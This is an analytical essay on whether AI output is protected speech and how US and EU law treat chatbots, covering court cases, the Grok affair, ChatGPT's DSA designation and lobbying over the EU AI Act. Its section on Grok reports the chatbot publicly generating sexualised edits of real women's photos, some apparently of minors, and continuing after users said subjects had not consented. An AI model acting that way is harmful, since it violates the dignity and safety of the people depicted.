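In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Washington think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) supports OpenAI's claim by citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court protected platforms' editorial choices. Barthold argues that developers also make such choices when they select training data, decide what to train a model towards and set its guardrails. The comparison works well for a deliberate policy, such as training a model to stay neutral on abortion, but less well for a particular sentence, because nobody at OpenAI reads the answer before the user does. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised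 a related doubt in her own opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are.

The user can claim to be the author of the output. EFF argues that the output often reflects human expression because the user's instructions shape it. Christopher Kohls had a strong claim of this kind in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He had used AI to make a parody advertisement in Kamala Harris's voice, and at his request a federal judge blocked most of a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls had used the software as a tool, so he didn't need to show that the software or its maker had any rights. The woman who asked the vaccine question contributed much less to the answer she got.

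She has a better claim as a reader. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The law violated the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign governments that printed it had no such rights to assert. EFF and Barthold both apply this right to chatbots, and an advantage of doing so is that nobody has to identify a speaker.

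The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, because developers build models that can produce almost any text and so aren't trying to communicate any particular message. Another argument for protection relies on readers' right to receive information. One objection to it is that people learn from many things that aren't speech, and a safety standard for thermometers doesn't violate anyone's right to receive information. But an essay on a disputed question, written in ordinary English, resembles a pamphlet much more than a thermometer reading. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons 2026) concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, and a court seems most likely to reach that conclusion by relying on readers' rights.

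European law allows a similar argument. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also covers receiving information, so a European user could object to a rule that made a chatbot withhold lawful answers.

### What American courts have decided

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' words were speech its users had a right to receive.

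Conway accepted part of this argument on 21 May 2025 and let the company rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with characters in video games, which the Supreme Court had held are protected by the First Amendment because games communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music. Conway wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech.

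Conway therefore never held that chatbot output is unprotected. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law-review article, she treated the app as a product for the claims about defective design and failure to warn, which let those claims proceed. A jury could have found the company liable without any court deciding whether its chatbots' words were speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

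Free-speech groups had wanted an early appeal. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objected that Conway had started by presuming the output was not expressive and had overlooked several groups with rights at stake. FIRE warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. EFF also filed a brief, but Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court. FIRE's warning is reasonable, but a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss mostly answers the arguments she is given, and the company had offered little support for this one.

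Other courts have dealt with chatbots through defamation law. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and ChatGPT warned users about errors. In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar lawsuit dismissed at an early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The plaintiff, the activist Robby Starbuck, says Google's AI made false statements about him. Neither case settles whether the First Amendment covers AI output in general, because defamation is unprotected anyway.

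These lawsuits show a risk for companies that want to claim a chatbot's words as their own speech. A newspaper has a right to choose what it prints but can be liable if it prints libel. A company that claims the same right for its chatbot may find it harder to disown a false answer as an unforeseeable error. It also risks losing the protection of Section 230, which doesn't cover content that a service helped to create.

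OpenAI is being sued over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company asked a federal court to throw out a claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment cannot shield the company. She could win that point even if chatbot output is usually speech, because the First Amendment doesn't protect a human adviser who knowingly helps someone plan a murder either. The difficulty would be showing that the help was given knowingly. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that the key question about any regulation is "what the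 regulation seeks to do", together with its effect on speech.

### Rules that make companies disclose things

Many AI safety rules require a company to test a model, write a report or publish a summary, without restricting the model's output. The American objection to such rules comes from the doctrine of compelled speech, which bars the government from making people express views they don't hold. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), ruling that schools could not force children to salute the flag. Courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products, as in *Zauderer*.

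In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court considered a Californian law of 2022 that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. California said it merely wanted transparency. The court held that a company cannot define hate speech without taking a position on a political controversy, so the more lenient standard for factual disclosures did not apply. It told the lower court to block the reporting requirements on these topics while the case went on, and California agreed in a February 2025 settlement not to enforce them.

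X did not have to show that California had ordered it to remove anything. That makes the precedent useful to AI companies, because regulators usually ask for a document when they want to know how a company handles a danger. But it helps only against some requests, such as a demand to report which of a model's political answers are harmful. That report would be an opinion much like the ones California demanded from X, while a report of how many hours the company spent testing the model would disclose a fact.

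In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, tried to extend the doctrine by suing over a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. A list of data sources is closer to fact than opinion, and xAI seemed mainly worried about its trade secrets.

### The Grok affair

The most direct overlap between platform law and AI involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI makes and X offers inside its social network. In December 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Requests for such images reached an estimated 6,700 an hour, according to *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026). The paper cites estimates by AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, that about half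 of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

Estimates of the worst material are less certain. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head was among the five Europeans Rubio had just barred. Some of the images might not meet a legal definition of abuse material. DiResta and Szóka think pictures of a 14-year-old actress in a bikini probably would not meet the American definition, though they find such pictures indefensible.

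Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, which Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "monetizing abuse". Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, tried to prevent people in Britain from seeing them, and removed them quickly. The regulator anticipated the free-speech argument by saying it was "not a censor" and did not tell platforms which posts to delete. It added that the Online Safety Act did not require X to restrict what people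 in other countries could see.

Musk had already accused British ministers of wanting "any excuse for censorship". He also complained that they were singling out X when other chatbots could edit photographs too. Ofcom had previously fined an AI "nudification" site over its age checks, which weakens that complaint. Grok also published its pictures on a large social network, often in a reply that the woman pictured would see.

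American officials and politicians were divided. The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that Musk shared a post in which Representative Anna Paulina Luna threatened sanctions against Britain and its prime minister, Keir Starmer, if Britain blocked X. GB News' *Labour 'wants any excuse for censorship' says Elon Musk* reports that Sarah Rogers of the State Department mocked the British position in posts that Musk endorsed. The State Department said that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech". But the British minister David Lammy said that JD Vance had privately agreed that the images were "entirely unacceptable", according to *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz called for guardrails, and California's attorney general opened an investigation.

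X gave way on 14 January and said it had stopped the Grok account worldwide from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The worldwide change supports the objectors' claim that foreign pressure alters what Americans can do on American platforms, although the pressure also came from American politicians and from the women in the pictures.

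### Was it censorship?

DiResta and Szóka distinguish three meanings of "censorship": a factual claim that somebody suppressed speech, a legal claim that a government violated the First Amendment, and a moral claim that the suppression was wrong. If X stops Grok from undressing people in photographs, it has suppressed something in the factual sense. The legal claim fails when X acts on its own, and Musk did not supply the argument that the moral claim needs. X's own rules already prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented.

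American law is also closer to British law on these images than the argument implied. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the government may not ban sexual images of entirely invented children unless they are obscene. But federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect abuse images made by altering pictures of real children, and six state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. Its definition covers nudity and sexual acts, but not a fake picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini. A British or European penalty over that kind of picture would raise a real disagreement about speech.

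The threat to block X raised a more serious free-speech objection. FIRE compared X and Grok to printing presses and said governments should prosecute the people who make unlawful images, not shut down a service that tens of millions of people use. Prosecuting users would have been slow against thousands of images an hour, and on its own it would not have held the company that built the tool responsible. But FIRE's objection to a block is strong, since most of what people write on X has nothing to do with Grok. Ofcom partly agreed, saying a block would be a significant intervention because of its impact on free expression in Britain, and it never applied for one.

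### What the investigations have found

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a second case on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It is also examining whether X submitted a special risk report before launching features that could substantially change those risks, a duty X could breach even if no illegal images appeared.

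Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to cover it. X may answer that it read the law differently, but the duty would be nearly worthless if a platform could leave out its most-discussed new feature.

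Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some accounts that had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X because of a fault unrelated to Grok. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. Ofcom is still considering whether X failed to protect people from illegal content, and promised another update by the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

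Neither regulator had decided its Grok case by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle asks what the EU can expect to achieve on disinformation if it cannot enforce the DSA against child abuse images. Her comparison also suggests a risk to free speech. Few people will defend X over these images, so the Commission could win a broad ruling on what counts as a related system and later apply it to a chatbot's lawful opinions.

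### Why the British law missed most of Grok

The Online Safety Act covers Grok only in some settings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

If a man replied to a post on X asking Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph, other users could see the result, and X had legal duties to deal with it. If he made the same picture alone in the separate Grok app, the duties on illegal content did not apply, because nobody else encountered it through the service. Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI for the creation of illegal images in the app, but it could still consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography. Britain made it an offence to create or request such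 images of adults from 6 February 2026, so the man might be committing a crime in either case.

Parliament later gave ministers the power to extend the Act to chatbots that fall outside it. The effect on speech depends on the regulations they write. If ministers applied only the duties on illegal content, the main effect would be to put the app under the same rules as the reply on X. A duty to protect children from harmful but legal content would affect much more ordinary conversation. For example, a teenager may ask a chatbot about self-harm because he wants help, and a company that fears a fine may train the model to end the conversation.

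### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The Commission has used an existing law, the DSA, to regulate chatbots. On 31 August 2026 it designated three more services as "very large": ChatGPT in the search-engine category, and Reddit and Roblox in the platform category. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* says all three must comply with the DSA's strictest duties by January 2027.

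To count as a search engine under the DSA, a service must in principle be able to search the whole web. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that the category should include services that compose an answer instead of listing links, because both do the same job for the user. OpenAI had made the Commission's task easier. In its DSA transparency reports, it had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). It had also declared 159.1 million monthly users of the search feature in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

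Those users are only part of ChatGPT's audience, and many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the designation covers the part that retrieves information, not the chat function, and that the platform label would have brought a shield from liability. That shield protects companies that store what other people write, so it would have been a poor fit for ChatGPT, which writes its own answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Vergnolle raises the same question about Grok.

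If the woman with the vaccine question lived in Lyon and ChatGPT searched the web for her, OpenAI would have to consider whether such answers could harm public health or civic debate. The objection about lawful posts on Facebook applies here too, and is stronger in one respect. Facebook can leave a misleading post up and recommend it less often, but ChatGPT usually gives one answer, so changing it replaces what the user would have read. If OpenAI changed the model itself, Americans might get the new answer as well. OpenAI could avoid that by giving the model different instructions in Europe, which would be easier than maintaining separate rulebooks for human moderators.

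However, the designation does not tell OpenAI what ChatGPT should say about vaccines, and the DSA also requires the company to consider harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism. Researchers will gain access to data that could reveal whether the model favours certain publishers or political opinions. People who suspect chatbots of bias against conservatives could use that access too.

Republicans in Congress were interested in chatbots well before the designation. In March 2025 Jim Jordan asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. In November he subpoenaed OpenAI's messages with foreign governments. The Commission had confirmed a month earlier that it was considering designating ChatGPT, though the timing does not prove a connection. To make the case about ChatGPT that it made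 about TikTok, his committee would need messages in which European officials pressed OpenAI over the model's lawful answers.

Washington's most visible statement after the designation was about innovation, not speech. On 1 September, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not treat every new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", but he was not responding to the ChatGPT decision in particular. Henna Virkkunen told Axios at the same meeting that the United States was arriving at similar protections through court cases and state laws, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. *Garcia* and the Florida State lawsuits partly support her claim, although a settlement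 binds only the company that signs it.

### Content, audience or design?

One way to judge whether an AI rule threatens speech is to look at what triggers it. A rule may depend on what the output says or shows, who may see it, or how a company builds and checks the system. The free-speech objection is usually strongest against rules about content and weakest against rules about design, but the details of a rule can reverse that order.

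A deepfake ban depends on what the picture shows, so an American court would scrutinize it closely. A ban on realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented has a good chance of surviving, because it covers little that anyone has a right to publish. A ban on misleading videos of politicians would also cover satire, and Kohls's case suggests that American courts would block it. The EU's ban on nudification tools is also partly a design rule, because it requires some companies to take precautions before anyone makes an image.

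A child-safety duty still lets adults get the material, though they may have to prove their age. Under *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, such a duty is fairly safe in American law if it covers pornography, including a chatbot's sexual role-play. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that banned the sale of violent video games to children. A duty to keep teenagers away from a chatbot's frank but lawful conversation about drugs or suicide would be more like the video-game law than like a restriction on pornography.

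A hazard evaluation requires a developer to find out, for example, whether its model would help someone make a virus more dangerous. The speech objection to this requirement is weak, because it applies whatever opinions the model expresses and does not remove any answers. The objection becomes stronger if the developer must publish a judgement about contested ideas, as X had to in California, or if the regulator uses the test to demand changes to lawful answers about politics. Even a narrow biological test can affect what people read, because a developer may respond to a bad result by training the model to refuse a whole area of virology, including a student's harmless questions.

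## How much of the campaign against the EU AI Act is about speech?

American officials and companies complain about the EU AI Act mostly because of cost, legal uncertainty and slower innovation. They rarely make a free-speech case against it, though they could against a few parts. They have mainly targeted the duties on general-purpose models, and most of those duties have little to do with anyone's opinions.

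### Which duties touch expression?

The labelling duties in Article 50 come closest to regulating ordinary publishing. They cover text as well as chatbots and artificial images. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform people about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. For example, a campaign group that has a model write articles about a referendum and posts them unread must label them. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use, so a private person can post an AI-written opinion without labelling it.

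The campaign group might have a case in an American court. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets, partly because authors have the right to decide what to leave out. But an AI label reveals less than a name does. The stated aim of the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) is to reduce deception and manipulation. Many organisations seem willing to comply, as more than 180 had signed a separate code on labelling by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

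Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that pretends to be in danger so that a lonely user will hand over his savings would probably meet these conditions. Openly arguing for leaving the EU would not, because users can still weigh the chatbot's argument and reject it. A regulator might interpret "manipulative" broadly, but would still have to show actual or likely significant harm.

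The Act also treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence how people vote. Software that only plans a campaign's leaflet rounds falls outside this category. A chatbot's maker will have to meet the high-risk duties if the chatbot is meant to urge people to vote for a party, but not if it is meant to sell shoes. An American court would probably be suspicious of a law that puts heavier duties on political persuasion than on advertising.

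The AI Act comes closest to the Digital Services Act in recital 110, which lists the spread of false content among the systemic risks of the most powerful models. False content is often lawful, so the Commission could in theory press OpenAI over a model's lawful answers, much as Jim Jordan's committee says the Commission pressed platforms over lawful posts.

The Code of Practice narrows that risk somewhat, because false content is not among the four dangers that every maker of such a model must assess. Harmful manipulation is among them. The term means roughly that a model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Including persuasion is troublesome because much political speech is simply persuasion. A developer whose tests show that its model can change people's minds about immigration might train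 it to argue less persuasively.

The remaining duties on these models have little to do with speech. A developer can describe its model's architecture to a regulator, test whether the model can break into a power station's computers, and protect the model from theft without changing what anyone can say or read.

### What signatories of the Code promise

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code, and nearly 1,000 companies, campaign groups and academics took part. The experts presented their third draft in March 2025 and the final version that July.

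The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form about each model, with details such as its size, training and energy use. It keeps the form for regulators and shares parts of it with businesses that build on the model. Under the copyright chapter, the company promises not to bypass paywalls when it collects training data, to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals, and to accept complaints from rights holders. These two chapters are for makers of all general-purpose models. For models that can generate language, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for counting as general-purpose at 10^23 computing operations in training, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025).

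The chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. Before releasing such a model, the company must identify the dangers, test for them, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report. It must usually let outside evaluators test the model too. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model.

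Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were among the first signatories of the EU's AI Code of Practice in August 2025, but Meta refused to sign. A company that stays out must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act and can expect more inspections, according to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, rejecting those on paperwork and copyright. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Musk has often accused the EU of censorship over X, yet the chapter his AI company accepted covers harmful manipulation and has the clearest connection to speech.

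### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance made the best-known attempt to connect AI rules with censorship at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before his Munich speech. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reproduces his four main points, one of which was about speech. He said that AI had to stay "free from ideological bias" and that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". In the other three, he said he wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and promised policies that would create jobs.

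In Paris, Vance directed his complaint about European speech rules at the Digital Services Act, criticising its "massive regulations" and its approach to "policing so-called misinformation", CBS News reported. His remarks about AI and censorship mostly concerned hostile governments that used AI to rewrite history and watch their citizens, and American models that he considered politically biased. He discussed both AI rules and censorship in the speech but did not explain how the AI Act censors speech.

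Some listeners connected free speech and AI regulation more firmly than Vance had. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his address as a rejection of "risk-averse, speech-limiting" European regulation. The United States declined to sign the summit's international statement on AI.

In July 2025 Trump himself ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and companies can decline to sell to it. But the order deals more directly with the opinions expressed in a model's output than most of the AI Act does.

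### The campaign against the Code

Two months after the Paris speech, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the Code. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the letter urged them not to adopt it in its current form. The US government has not published the letter, but a person who knew its contents told Bloomberg that it called the Code excessively burdensome and also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). The Bloomberg article mentions Jordan's letters about Americans' free speech as a separate matter. The Mission's letter may contain a speech argument too, but the people who described it to reporters emphasised the burden.

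American companies meanwhile kept working on the text, according to an EU official quoted in Kroet (2025), *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigate lobbying, concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules, Euronews reported. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

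*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from early 2025 in the German parliament's lobbying register, gives a good idea of industry's objections. It objects to the draft's copyright rules, its compulsory outside assessments, and disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or help hackers. The draft would apparently also have made companies describe how they dealt with harmful content in their training data. The paper objects to this on trade-secret grounds and not on free-speech grounds. A free-speech objection would have been an obvious one, since a company has to decide what counts as harmful, and X had defeated a similar Californian demand that way.

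Meta's complaints were similar. In February 2025 its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called the draft Code "unworkable and infeasible". When he announced in July that Meta would not sign, he cited legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and said the Code would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe. These objections were not about speech, although Mark Zuckerberg had accused Europe of censorship in January.

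Google signed the Code, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. Google also said the final version of the Code was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first draft. That fits the critics' view that lobbying had softened the text, although it does not show which company's arguments worked.

Industry made the same kind of argument about the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act in 2026. When EU negotiators reached a deal in May, the trade groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026).

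### The costs to American companies

The most developed American case against the whole Act is Nagrath (2026), *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, which the think tank ITIF published on 22 September. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear most of the cost because they supply most of the AI that Europe uses. American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Of twelve developers that have probably trained a model above the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European.

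She also objects that fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft had a turnover of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue. An actual fine should be much lower, because the Commission must keep it proportionate, but investors have reason to notice the maximum.

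Nagrath's last argument is that Chinese developers face much smaller compliance costs, because their chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, and so can spend more on research and on markets elsewhere. The difference exists mainly because American companies have succeeded in Europe. A Chinese company that won a large share of that market would face the same duties, and four of the twelve developers on her list are neither American nor European.

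Nagrath does not discuss free speech in her article on the AI Act, but she combined arguments about speech and commerce in her ITIF article on the GRANITE Act. She seems to consider the charge of censorship useful against the laws on online content, but not against the AI Act.

### The G20 meeting in Chapel Hill

The American government argued against new AI rules and regulators at the G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, who launched the Carolina Principles there, summed up the message as "more growth and innovation around the world", according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

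The business leaders at the meeting also talked about economics. Musk said EU policy "inhibits progress", according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Huang's advice would rule out much of the Code's chapter on safety and security, because that chapter is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

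Competition with China was more of a motive than a public argument. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that better Chinese models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology. That concern helps explain why Washington would oppose European rules, but it gives Europeans little reason to drop them.

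The ministers' agreed text is milder than the American position. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 governments aim to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to use new regulation only to fill gaps. They should also consider the "opportunity cost" of adopting a technology late. The published text contains no promise to avoid new regulators, although news reports described the principles as a call to do so. The text also affirms each member's "national sovereignty" in governing technology, which the EU could cite in defence of the AI Act.

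The principles include a sentence about respect for "fundamental freedoms", but they do not mention speech or censorship. The longer G20 (2026) ministerial statement has more about trade, including a reference to "unnecessary market access barriers". G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

### How often does speech come up?

| Source | Date | Target | Grounds |
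|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris | 11 February 2025 | AI regulation in general, and the DSA | Growth and jobs; censorship, mainly under the DSA |
| Lobbying paper in the German register | Early 2025 | Draft Code | Copyright, trade secrets, security, cost |
| US Mission's letter | April 2025 | Draft Code and AI Act | Excessive burden |
| Meta | July 2025 | Final Code | Legal uncertainty, overreach, slower development |
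| Google | July 2025 | AI Act and Code | Slower development and use of AI |
| xAI | July 2025 | Code's chapters on transparency and copyright | Innovation, copyright |
| CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE | May 2026 | Digital Omnibus | Too little simplification |
| US government at the G20 | 1–2 September 2026 | New AI rules and regulators | Growth and innovation |
| Musk at the G20 | 1 September 2026 | EU technology rules | Slower progress |
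| Nagrath for ITIF | 22 September 2026 | AI Act | Compliance costs, fines, competition with China |

Speech comes up in one of the ten entries in the table, mainly as a complaint about a different law. The most common objections are cost and slower innovation. Legal uncertainty matters most to Meta, and China is prominent only in Nagrath's article. The table does not cover every objector. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, is unusual in counting the AI Act among Europe's attacks on free expression.

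The simplest explanation is that most of the Act offers little basis for a free-speech objection. A company would not be credible if it accused the EU of censorship for asking about its cybersecurity. The companies were also negotiating the details of the Code with the Commission, and officials could respond more easily to a specific request, such as changing a reporting deadline, than to an accusation of tyranny. Free-speech arguments could become more common if the AI Office starts asking how persuasive a model is, or how often it gives false answers about politics.

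### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the final amendments took effect before the Act's next deadline on 2 August 2026. The largest change was a delay to the duties on high-risk systems. Those for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Makers of systems that try to influence voters also gain sixteen months, but only because those systems are in the high-risk category.

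The Omnibus left the main duties on general-purpose models in place, although the US Mission, Meta and xAI had attacked those rules. It also added bans on systems for making sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which the Commission had not asked for. Henna Virkkunen initially thought existing laws were enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. After the Grok affair, the Parliament and national governments wanted more. The clearest effect of the Omnibus on expression was therefore a new restriction, the opposite of what a successful free-speech campaign would have produced.

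A less visible change gave more power to the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large platforms and search engines. Grok on X fits both descriptions. The Commission presented the change as sparing companies from dealing with many national regulators, and large American companies may well prefer it. People who already distrust the Commission's handling of X under the Digital Services Act will see it gaining a second set of powers over the platform.

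Europeans had their own reasons for wanting a delay. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, so manufacturers could not be sure how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission declined at the time, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

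European politicians also asked for delays. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause, and that November France and Germany backed a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk AI systems. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of EU technology law in an influential report in September 2024, before Trump won re-election.

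American pressure probably helped bring about the changes, but their pattern points more to European influence. If Washington had been decisive, the EU would probably have postponed the duties on general-purpose models, since American companies make most of those models. Instead, it postponed duties that also worried European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. This evidence is not conclusive, because American companies also gained from the delay. Nagrath points out that they supply many of Europe's high-risk systems, including police software from Palantir.

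American and European lobbying are also hard to separate. DIGITALEUROPE's members include large American companies, and CCIA is an American trade group with an office in Brussels. Both wanted the Omnibus to go further, while the consumer group BEUC thought it had already gone too far and weakened important protections.

### The first enforcement of the Act

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies over their general-purpose models, demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

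The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they mostly concerned safety and copyright, AFP reported in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Makers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request can precede an investigation but does not mean that the company has broken the law.

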